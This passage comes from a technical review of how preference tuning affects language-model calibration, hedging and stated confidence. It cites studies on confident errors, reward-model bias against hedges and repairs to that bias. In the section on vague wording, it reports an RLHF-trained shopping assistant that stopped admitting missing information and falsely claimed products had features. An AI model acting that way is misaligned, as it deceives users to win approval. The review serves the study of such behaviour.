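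They then put a ceiling on $\beta\Delta$ and set it lower for prompts where the reference model was less certain. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, its loss is flat, so it no longer changes the model. With this ceiling, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, 35% fewer than with standard DPO. This is good evidence that growing margins cause some of the errors, at least when training continues for much longer than one pass.

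The ECE results are harder to interpret because the tables are inconsistent. In the table covering all ten passes, ECE rises from 0.282 to 0.410 with standard DPO and from 0.279 to 0.363 with the ceiling, which would mean that something besides the margin was damaging calibration. But other tables put ECE after one pass at about 0.377 with standard DPO and 0.362 with the ceiling. If those values are right, the ceiling prevented almost all further damage.

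In single-pass runs, lowering the penalty strength $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.10 and then to 0.05 raised the number of confident errors from 1,595 to 1,630 and then to 1,701. Tying the model less closely to the reference model made its probabilities more extreme, as expected from the theory of reinforcement learning with a penalty.

### Reward as a lower temperature

Under the formula given earlier for the ideal result of RLHF, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Suppose that the reward rises in proportion to the log-probability of an answer under the starting model, so that $r(x,y) = c\,\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ plus a constant, with $c > 0$. Substituting this gives

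$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

Setting a model's temperature to $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalises the results, so values of $T$ below 1 shift probability towards the most likely options. On this assumption, RLHF has the same effect as lowering the starting model's temperature to $\beta/(\beta + c)$.

If two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and $c$ is 1.5 times $\beta$, the power is 2.5 and the probabilities become about 0.89 and 0.11. Their order does not change. Applying a temperature of 2.5 to the tuned model would restore the original probabilities.

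Reward could plausibly rise with log-probability because answers to which a pretrained model assigns high probability are more often right, and raters tend to prefer right answers. Raters may also prefer conventional wording. But reward can also depend on other things. For example, if it adds one unit to the less likely of two answers, whatever its probability, and $\beta$ is 0.5, that answer goes from 0.3 to about 0.76 and becomes the more likely one. Changing the temperature cannot undo this, because temperature never alters the order of the options. Trying to repair a tuned model with a single temperature therefore tests what kind of change training made.

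*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. A version trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless appeared very badly calibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on three different evaluations. Because the same temperature worked for all three, this is stronger evidence of uniform sharpening than three separately fitted values would have been.

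Their explanation was that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. They also cited earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a pretrained model at a lower temperature. If the derivation above applies, the fact that a temperature of 2.5 repaired the calibration means that training had the effect of a temperature of about 0.4. The result is also slight evidence about the bundle hypothesis, because this model had been through harmlessness training and its token probabilities became more extreme, with no sign of caution.

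Kadavath and colleagues described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. Adjusting the temperature is also of limited use for catching errors. When a question has two options, rescaling does not change how questions rank by confidence, so ECE can improve a great deal while AUROC stays the same.

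*The Alignment Paradox* varied the temperature used to sample its models' answers, which is a different test from rescaling the recorded confidence. It did check whether confidence still ranked answers correctly among those at 0.95 or higher, and found an AUROC of 0.66 for the tuned Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B. Post-training had squeezed the scores into a narrow range near one without removing all the information in them. Using that information to discard the least confident fifth of these answers raised accuracy modestly, from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

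### What repeated sampling loses

A user who cannot see token probabilities can ask the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree. Sharpening damages this signal more than the probabilities themselves, because someone who can see the probability of 0.89 can rescale it to 0.7, while someone who sees only ten identical answers has nothing to rescale. In the example with two answers, ten samples all agree about 3% of the time before post-training and 32% afterwards.

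*The Alignment Paradox* reports that semantic uncertainty, measured as an entropy, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models but only 0.51 in tuned ones. A related test, limited to answers with a confidence of 0.95 or higher, gave an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54, but that limit makes a low score almost guaranteed. A three-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about 0.86, so sampling will usually repeat it whether it is right or wrong.

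Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers from a tuned Qwen3-14B to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped them by how many pairs of adjacent characters they shared. For 40% of questions, all ten answers fell into one group. On those questions, the measured semantic uncertainty is zero for both right and wrong answers, so its AUROC must be 0.5. The average entropy of the token probabilities within a single answer had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.603.

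Liu compared the tuned model with its pretrained version on 200 of the questions. The share of questions with only one group rose from 1.0% before tuning to 28.5% after, and the average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58. Sampling at a higher temperature helped little, and in a smaller test at a temperature of 1.5, 38% of questions still produced a single group.

This is compatible with the successful repair in 2022. If tuning raises probabilities to the power 2.5, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 lowers the power only to about 1.67, and an answer that started at 0.7 still has a probability of 0.80. Tuning may also have changed Qwen3-14B in ways that temperature cannot reverse. Liu did not need to settle this, because his aim was to show that sampling is an unreliable guide to uncertainty in some tuned models.

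The loss varies greatly between models. In the Zephyr lineage, the share of questions with a single group rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. In the Tülu 3 lineage, it was 0% after SFT and only 0.5% at the end. Yet Tülu 3's confident errors grew more than thirteenfold in *The Alignment Paradox*. Post-training can evidently sharpen a model's probabilities on short factual answers while leaving its longer answers varied.

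Some of that variety may only be in the wording. Pretrained models averaged more than nine groups for ten answers, which seems too many to all be different opinions about one question. When Liu grouped the tuned Qwen answers with a measure that is less sensitive to wording, the share of questions with a single group rose from 40% to 79%. Raising the length limit from 40 to 200 tokens lowered the share from 32% to 8% in a test on 50 questions, although his abstract gives 33.5% for 200 tokens on a larger set. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the difference between the pretrained and tuned Qwen models is large, and he measured both in the same way.

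These results make the epistemic reading harder to test. A tuned model's sampled answers may vary too little for researchers to compare that variation with its hedges, even if the model represents its uncertainty in some other way.

### Tests in which calibration improved

Calibration does not always get worse after tuning. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) compared pretrained and tuned versions of models from six open families on five sets of multiple-choice questions. ECE was lower after tuning in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU and OLMo-7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage.

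They then replaced ECE with the static calibration error (SCE), which takes the probability of every option into account, and changed how they measured confidence. When they based confidence on the whole text of each option, SCE rose or barely changed. When they based it on the least probable token in each option, SCE fell by 1% to 6% for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on two of the test sets. Calibration got worse for every model on every test only when they used the probability of the option's letter.

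Oh and Hwang's results support the conclusion that tuning reliably harms calibration when the model has to pick a letter, but may or may not harm it when a researcher scores the text of each option. They had a good reason to prefer letters, since the options in a question often share most of their text, as with several masses that differ only in the exponent. But their own conclusion, that tuning "consistently" harms calibration under stricter conditions, is too strong, because they settled on this combination of conditions after others had given mixed results.

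GPT-4's plot also used answer letters, the format in which post-training most consistently harms calibration. Only the developer of a closed model can repeat that before-and-after comparison, because outsiders have no access to the pretrained version. None of these studies covers a closed model from 2026 or shows whether any developer of such a model publishes its calibration before and after tuning.

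### The chance of an action or a degree of belief

Calibration tests use a token probability as a measure of the model's confidence that an answer is true. For a tuned model, the probability may be better understood as the chance that the model will give that answer. This chance can differ from the model's confidence without the model making an error.

Suppose the answer to a certain kind of yes-or-no question is "yes" 70% of the time, and nothing available to the model distinguishes the cases. Let $q$ be the probability that it gives to "yes". In pretraining, its expected loss is

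$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, so pretraining encourages the model to match the true frequency. If training instead rewards the model with one point for each right answer, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The best policy is always to answer "yes". On a calibration plot this looks like severe overconfidence, with a probability of 1 and an accuracy of 0.7, although the model may represent the odds perfectly well. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model would hold $q$ somewhat below 1.

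The objection also explains why post-training damages calibration most consistently in the letter format, where the model answers by choosing a letter and post-training rewards good choices. A pretrained model's probabilities are still predictions of what a writer would put next, not pure beliefs, and they match the truth only as far as the training text does.

Preference tuning arguably still loses something valuable. Pretraining directly rewarded the model for probabilities that matched frequencies, but preference tuning does not, because raters judge the answer without seeing its probability. One response is that users should ask the model how sure it is, but whether its stated confidence is any better has to be tested separately.

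Some results in *The Alignment Paradox* suggest that information about correctness survives tuning. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to tell confident right answers from confident errors. With activations from three quarters of the way through the network, the classifier's AUROC was 0.79 for Mistral-7B after ten passes of DPO and 0.78 for the comparison version.

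They also told models to reply "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. In the detailed results, this removed 75% of Qwen3-8B's confident errors and 35% of its confident right answers. All of these answers had a probability of at least 0.95, so a 0.95 threshold could not have separated the wrong ones from the right ones, as the instruction partly did. The instruction had little effect on Mistral-7B, removing 8% of its errors and 3% of its right answers. The preprint's summary table again conflicts with the detailed results, because it attributes the same loss of right answers to LLaMA-3-8B, with only a 5.6% reduction in errors.

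The objection therefore seems right that overconfident probabilities are weak evidence that a tuned model has lost track of what it knows. They are still a practical problem for anyone who uses them as confidence scores. Based on the main comparison's figures, a system that accepted every answer to which the tuned Qwen3-8B assigned a probability of 0.95 or higher would accept a false answer about one time in four.

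## Counts of hedges and the scores reward models give them

OpenAI based its accounts of hedging in InstructGPT and GPT-4 on remarks and a few printed examples. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and found a different pattern, in which models trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than doubt. They collected the models' answers between June and November 2023, so the models are now outdated. They suggested that the pattern arose because reward models score hedged answers too low. This explanation is still relevant because researchers found the same bias in leading reward models in 2026.

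### Nine deployed models in 2023

Zhou and colleagues asked nine models 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and text-davinci-003, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 chat model, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. Each model received every question with 49 different prompts, making 125,244 queries across the nine models. One prompt contained only the question, eight asked for step-by-step reasoning, 24 asked the model to indicate how certain it was, and 16 asked for both.

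When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of answers included any marker of confidence or doubt. The share rose to 16% when the prompt asked for reasoning and to 65% when it asked for a degree of certainty. On average, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% contained a hedge. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. Two smaller models, LLaMA-2-7B and Claude-Instant, used more hedges than strengtheners, and Claude-2 was fairly balanced.

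The hedges carried some information about accuracy. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers with a strengthener (a claim of certainty) 53% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. But a wrong answer was about as likely to have a strengthener as a hedge. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that wrong answers with a strengthener (47% of 20%) and wrong answers with a hedge (68% of 14%) each made up between 9% and 10% of all answers.

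### Which stage of training reversed the pattern

To find where the preference for certainty came from, Zhou and colleagues gave the same prompts to three GPT-3 models: davinci (pretrained), text-davinci-002 (supervised) and text-davinci-003 (trained with RLHF). They also compared pretrained LLaMA-2 models with their chat versions. Hedges outnumbered strengtheners in the pretrained and supervised models, but the reverse was true in the models trained with RLHF. Zhou and colleagues attributed the reversal to RLHF because the supervised model behaved like the pretrained one.

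The InstructGPT results on TruthfulQA, with fewer noncommittal answers than the supervised model gave, point the same way.

The reversal, in which strengtheners became more common than hedges, could have happened even if the models hedged more. For example, hedges could have risen from 10% to 15% of answers while strengtheners rose from 5% to 25%. The pretrained models are also an awkward baseline, as GPT-3 was in the pumpkin example, because they received no solved examples and may not have treated "indicate your certainty" as an instruction. Only the GPT-3 family had a separate supervised model, so the claim that RLHF and not supervised fine-tuning caused the change depends on that family alone.

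The preference for strengtheners persisted even at the maximum sampling temperature, although a higher temperature had largely corrected the calibration of token probabilities in Anthropic's RLHF model. The change in wording therefore seems to involve more than a general sharpening of probabilities, as would be expected if training had rewarded some phrasings over others.

### What one reward model and its training data favoured

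Zhou and colleagues then tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", and recorded the model's scores for 183 pairs. In a separate study, 25 people saw similar openings and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

| Opening of the reply | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
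|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

People treated plain statements almost exactly like claims of certainty. A model that stops hedging will therefore sound certain, even if it never uses words like "definitely".

The reward model gave its highest scores to answers with no comment on certainty and its lowest to hedged answers. Answers with strengtheners scored more than three points below plain statements, so the model was not simply rewarding confidence.

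Plain statements score 5.9 points higher than hedges. If these scores work like those of InstructGPT's reward model, where a difference approximates the log odds of a rater's choice, raters would pick the plain version about 360 times as often as the hedged one. The preference data behind the reward model show a much smaller preference. Zhou and colleagues pooled four datasets and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones, or odds of at most about 1.2 to 1 in favor of the plain text.

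The test inputs may explain much of this difference. The openings contained no answer, so they were unlike the complete texts that raters had compared, and a reward model can give erratic scores to unfamiliar input.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that human raters are biased against uncertainty, but their data could also come from raters who cared only about correctness. In their test of deployed models, hedged answers were wrong more often than strengthened ones. If the same is true in the preference data, such raters would also reject more hedged texts. One of the four datasets appears from its name to be synthetic, so the pooled figures may not reflect human judgement alone.

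### Hedging an answer that is right

To separate a reward model's penalty for hedging from its penalty for wrong answers, researchers have to add a hedge without changing the answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three were from the Skywork series, including the model that then led RewardBench2, a leaderboard for reward models. The fourth was from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

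The questions came from MMLU, BigBench, PlausibleQA (which pairs questions with believable wrong answers) and GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of a set of school mathematics problems. For each one, the researchers compared "The answer is X" with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They wrote down the order in which a good reward model should score a correct answer $C$ and an incorrect answer $I$, with or without the hedge $U$:

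$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

By this standard, a reward model may lower a right answer's score for an unnecessary hedge, but a hedged right answer should still score higher than any wrong answer. A wrong answer should score higher with a hedge than without one.

All five reward models were less accurate when the correct answer was hedged, meaning that it outscored an incorrect answer less often. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. For the top model on the leaderboard, average accuracy over the four question sets fell from about 73% to 46%, so an unhedged wrong answer outscored a hedged correct one more than half the time.

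Hedging a wrong answer rarely raised its score. The leading model scored the hedged version higher in 0.7% of cases on the mathematics questions and 2.4% on MMLU. The Allen Institute model was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

The inserted hedge is strong. In the 2023 user study, people relied on answers that began with the nearly identical "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" only 8% of the time, compared with 44% for "I think it's". A milder hedge might lower an answer's score less, but Fein and colleagues used only one wording in this test.

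### Removing the penalty

Fein and colleagues repaired the reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its final-layer activations, and computes the score from that list. They averaged the activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without hedges, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every answer before the model computed its score:

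$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

In two dimensions, if $\mathbf{p}$ is $(1, 0)$ and an answer's activations are $(3, 2)$, the repair changes them to $(0, 2)$, so the score can no longer depend on the first number.

After the repair, the average penalty for hedging a correct answer ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 percentage points across models. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%, so the repair did not noticeably damage the models' other judgements. Where the original and repaired models ranked RewardBench2 responses differently, GPT-5.1 rated the responses that the repaired models scored higher as expressing more uncertainty, so the repair affected hedges beyond the one sentence used to build it.

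Fein and colleagues divided the questions by whether a reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly, which serves as a stand-in for the model's uncertainty. The table shows how often each model scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version on MMLU, before and after the repair that removed the blanket penalty on hedges.

| Reward model | Questions it ranked correctly | Questions it ranked wrongly |
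|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 64% → 58% | 49% → 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99.5% → 63% | 95% → 42% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 99.8% → 70% | 99% → 50% |
| Allen Institute | 96% → 75% | 82% → 41% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99.7% → 65% | 99% → 34% |

Before the repair, the three Skywork models favoured the plain version almost every time, whether or not they ranked the answers correctly. Afterwards, all five models still favoured plain wording on questions they had ranked correctly, and four clearly favoured hedged wording on questions they had ranked wrongly. The pattern was weaker on the mathematics questions, where Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured the plain version 74% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and still did so 61% of the time on questions it ranked wrongly.

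These reward models therefore contained information about which answers deserved a hedge, but their general penalty on hedging had largely hidden it. After the repair, however, on MMLU questions that the models ranked correctly, they scored the hedged version higher than the unhedged one between 25% and 42% of the time. A language model trained against a repaired reward model might learn some unnecessary hedges along with the useful ones.

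The table also supports the suspicion that the 2023 test exaggerated the OpenAssistant model's penalty for hedging. When scoring complete answers, that model penalized hedges the least of the five. The newer models penalized them much more, although they are better at most other judgements.

### Whether the penalty reaches the language model

A bias in a reward model matters to users only if the language model learns it. Fein and colleagues did not train language models, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They used the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model, whose accuracy had fallen by 27.1 points when the right answer was hedged, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small tuned model, for 600 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated the run with four random seeds. The language model's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level.

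Lamparth and colleagues found that confidence rose only when they added a penalty for long responses. Accuracy then fell on TriviaQA but did not change on MMLU. They attribute the rise in confidence to the model gaining reward by sounding sure once it could no longer gain reward through length. The penalty may also have discouraged hedges simply because they make responses longer. The two penalties tested subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, so a ten-token hedge would lower the reward by 0.4 or 0.8 points through its length alone.

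The run without a length penalty is the most direct evidence that training against a reward model that scores hedged answers lower doesn't always make a language model hedge less. But the starting model had already been through post-training and may have had few hedges to begin with. The same experiment on a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning would be more informative.

### Why the reports and the counts might disagree

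OpenAI's remarks imply that tuning adds hedges, while Zhou and colleagues' comparison and the later reward-model tests imply that it discourages them. Both claims could be true if they describe different conditions.

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to reward epistemic humility, and other teams may not have done so. The preference against hedges in the pooled data is slight enough that such an instruction could reverse it. However, Zhou and colleagues did not report the four datasets separately, so it is unclear from their figures whether the instructions made a difference. Separate results would also help test the bundle hypothesis, because one of the datasets contains Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. If harmlessness training encourages hedging, hedged replies should win more often in comparisons about harm than in those about helpfulness.

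The age of the models explains little of the disagreement. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 tended to hedge, but later that year Zhou and colleagues found that GPT models, including GPT-4, strongly favoured strengtheners. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 in between, but both findings concern the same generation of model. There is also no sign that reward models are penalising hedges less over time, since all four of the newer ones penalised them more than the OpenAssistant model from 2023 did. None of these studies counts hedges in a leading language model released in 2026.

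The subject of the question probably matters more. Zhou and colleagues and Fein and colleagues used questions with one right answer, where a hedge adds little if the answer is correct. OpenAI's examples included a prediction about a cannonball and a question about women's right to vote. Both invite long replies, and the second also invites a show of balance. Tuned models are often vague on political subjects. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked five of them for political opinions and found "weasel words", meaning vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, in between 36% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 83% (GPT-4o-mini) of responses. In the 2023 study, only 5% of unprompted answers had any marker, though the two studies counted different things. Liang and colleagues also had no pretrained versions of these models, so their figures do not show that tuning made the models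 vague.

The subject cannot be the whole explanation, because the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined included summaries and conversations with an assistant as well as short factual answers, and the pooled figures still leaned slightly against hedges. Open-ended text does not always lead tuned models to hedge, either. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared advice from people and language models that were trying to persuade quiz-takers. People used hedges roughly 40% more often than the models did. Advisers who want to persuade have a reason to sound sure, so the results could differ for ordinary advice.

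Whether the prompt asked for hedges may matter just as much. The cannonball answer contained hedges that nobody requested, whereas most of the markers in the 2023 study came from prompts that told the model to express its certainty. Some of those prompts also specified whether to sound certain or uncertain, with wording such as "Using expressions of uncertainty". Choosing between "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure" on request is a different task from deciding whether to qualify an answer. A model could favour "I'm certain" when it must choose and still fill its advice with "generally" and "it depends" when nobody asks about certainty.

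The 5% figure for the bare question is a closer measure of unprompted hedging, but it combines hedges with strengtheners, covers only deployed models and includes single-letter answers. The 2023 comparison is therefore weak evidence of how often models hedge unprompted, though it is good evidence of the words they choose when asked about their certainty.

### More vague wording and fewer admissions of ignorance

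Some of the disagreement may come from treating hedging as one behaviour. Liang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In their main test, the model answered questions about products as a shopping assistant. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the feature the user wanted, such as whether a phone supported 5G. In a third of the cases, it had no information about that feature.

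Llama-3-8B indicated that the feature was unknown in 62.3% of those cases before RLHF and in 9.7% afterwards. The share in which it claimed that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Yet weasel words increased by 26.8% on the same shopping test, by 9.9% on a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios, and by 9.8% on political prompts. The definition of weasel words covered phrases such as "many experts say" and "it could be argued", and one example says that a product "may" help in "some" cases.

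In this experiment, RLHF increased the use of weasel words like "may" and "some" but nearly eliminated honest statements that the answer was unknown, so whether hedging appears to have risen or fallen depends on which is counted. Losing the honest statements was worse for the user, because the assistant's information called for them. The added weasel words did less harm. They were associated with worse purchases before RLHF, but the association was close to zero afterwards.

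The same distinction could apply to the earlier reports. A model that says "I'm not sure" admits a gap in knowledge, whereas GPT-4 avoided taking a side when it treated women's right to vote as debatable. The most common hedges that Zhou and colleagues counted were statements such as "I'm not sure" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer". Their count would include InstructGPT's claim that nobody could predict the pumpkin's fate only if its wording matched one of their patterns, and would leave out a reply that merely lists several views.

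The training in this experiment was unusually narrow, and a model also rewarded for accuracy would probably not lose so many admissions of ignorance. The count of weasel words is less reliable than the count of false claims about products because it relies on a language model, o3-mini, to judge the responses. Human raters agreed with one another only slightly on what counted as each form of bullshit, although o3-mini matched their majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases.

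### The missing count on open-ended text

No known study from 2025 or 2026 counts ordinary hedges in open-ended advice after each stage of training. The increase that OpenAI described therefore remains unmeasured in such advice, where it seems most likely.

The closest work covers other kinds of text. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) counted words that express uncertainty in solutions to competition mathematics problems, before and after two kinds of training. The frequency of these words changed much more than that of other words, so training can affect them specifically. But expressing doubt in the middle of a calculation often prompts a check, which is different from qualifying advice to a reader.

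*Do LLMs write like humans?* may already contain relevant data. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), it gave pretrained and instruction-tuned Llama models the first 500 words of human texts and measured 66 linguistic features in their continuations. The features come from the linguist Douglas Biber, and *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) lists hedges and "possibility modals" such as "might" in his scheme. Continuing a text is a fair task for a pretrained model, so this comparison also avoids the awkward baseline in the 2023 one. It would still not show how the models hedge when a user asks for advice.

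Researchers could directly test whether preference tuning makes models hedge more, because the developers of Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 released checkpoints from before and after that stage. *Not X, but When* (2026) used such checkpoints to study a Mandarin phrasing habit. It collected answers to 1,061 prompts from 12 checkpoints in five model families, each of which included a pretrained and a supervised version. With that many answers per checkpoint, researchers would probably detect a rise in the hedge rate from 5% to 8%.

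The Mandarin study also shows how such a test could mislead. The phrase appeared at most 1.41 times per 10,000 characters in the open checkpoints, but between 2.38 and 8.68 times in models available through commercial services. If hedging followed the same pattern, open checkpoints could show no increase even though hedging had increased in commercial models.

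## Confidence stated as a number when the model is asked

A user who cannot see token probabilities can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tried this in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Without extra training for the task, the models often stated probabilities that were better calibrated than the probabilities with which they produced their answers.

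The researchers used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. In the basic prompt, they asked only for one guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was right. In another version, they asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the most probable one. Token probabilities weren't available for most of these models, so for the comparison the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer.

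Each cell in the table gives three ECE values, in order, for agreement among samples, a probability stated with one guess, and a probability stated with four guesses.

| ECE | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
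| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

With one guess, the stated probability had the lower ECE in 12 of 15 cases. With four guesses, it did so in 14, and in the remaining case the difference was 0.001. Tian and colleagues compare the benefit of extra guesses to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. A simpler reason may also be that a model that has to divide its probability among four guesses has less left for the first.

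Agreement among samples is a weak baseline because post-training makes a model's samples more alike. For the Claude models, the researchers also kept the default sampling setting, which limits the choice at each step to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.7. If every token in an answer had a probability of 0.7 or more, that answer would appear in all ten samples and get a confidence of 1.

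The stated probabilities were not clearly better at ranking answers. Tian and colleagues started with the most confident answers and measured accuracy as they added less confident ones. The probability stated with one guess scored higher than agreement among samples in only 8 of 15 cases. Using it instead of agreement raised the score for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA from 0.462 to 0.622, but lowered the score for Llama-2 on TriviaQA from 0.865 to 0.793. These scores also depend on the model's overall accuracy, so they are not AUROCs.

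Models were about as well calibrated when they stated confidence in words as when they used numbers. In one test, the model chose from a list of phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and the researchers converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people. With this method, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.051, 0.148 and 0.241 on the three question sets. The last two were better than its results when it gave one guess with a numerical probability. Both GPT models chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA, the set designed to mislead.

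### What a purely stylistic account would predict

If a tuned model's statements about its uncertainty were only a matter of style, the confidence number it gives when asked would be unrelated to whether its answer is right. A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not rule this out, because a model can achieve it by giving every answer the same number, equal to its overall accuracy. Better evidence would be a higher number, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

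Kim and Kang used Tian and colleagues' prompt with five small open models. The stated probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.702 over 20 combinations of model and question set. Numbers chosen only for their tone would score about 0.5, so the stated probabilities must carry some information about the models' errors.

In other respects their results favour token probabilities. Stated probabilities had an average ECE of 0.433, worse than the figure of about 0.31 for token probabilities. On AUROC, stated confidence did better than token probabilities read after a bare question, but worse than those read in the prompt that had produced the answer. This choice clearly reversed which method scored higher in 8 of the 20 settings. The claim that stated probabilities are better calibrated therefore does not hold for tuned models in general, but these results do not contradict the claim that they are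 informative.

Kim and Kang also tested what affects the stated confidence by replacing the model's answer with another and having the model write only the probability. The reference answer received just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. The two received the same number in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received the higher number in 22%. Answers of the wrong type, taken from other questions, received an average confidence of 0.183. The number seems to depend largely on how hard the question looks and whether the answer is of a suitable type. It still helps a user decide which answers to check, but it is little help in choosing between two plausible answers to the same question.

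*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the request is minimal. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) summarises similar findings that stated confidence clusters at a few values and separates correct answers from errors less well than the model's token probabilities do.

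### Reward models that favour a high number

Tian and colleagues did not ask any pretrained model for its confidence, so their results cannot show whether RLHF improved or damaged stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues argued in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025, first posted in 2024) that RLHF damages it, and they traced the damage to reward models.

They took nearly 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models in which each pair has a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses, drawing high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. The first two columns of the table compare versions of the same response that differ only in this line. The last two show how often the reward model preferred the worse response, first without scores and then with a high score on the worse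 response and a low score on the better one.

| Reward model | Prefers high score, chosen response | Prefers high score, rejected response | Prefers rejected, no scores | Prefers rejected, scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% | 8% | 59% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 60% | 59% | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 97% | 94% | 17% | 52% |
| The same, after correction | 64% | 38% | 18% | 31% |

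The second column is better evidence of bias, because preferring high confidence is reasonable when the response is good. Two of the models almost always preferred a bad response when it claimed high confidence rather than low confidence. Tulu-2-DPO, a language model trained with DPO that can also serve as a reward model, had a much weaker bias.

Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally contain no confidence scores, so the bias must have come from something else, perhaps the penalty on hedged wording that Fein and colleagues later measured. A reward model might also treat "Confidence: 9" as a high mark for the response.

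### Ordinary PPO

These experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises the probability of high-scoring responses in steps of limited size. Leng and colleagues found that the stated confidence of released models was spread over the scale after supervised fine-tuning and concentrated near the top after PPO or direct preference optimization (DPO).

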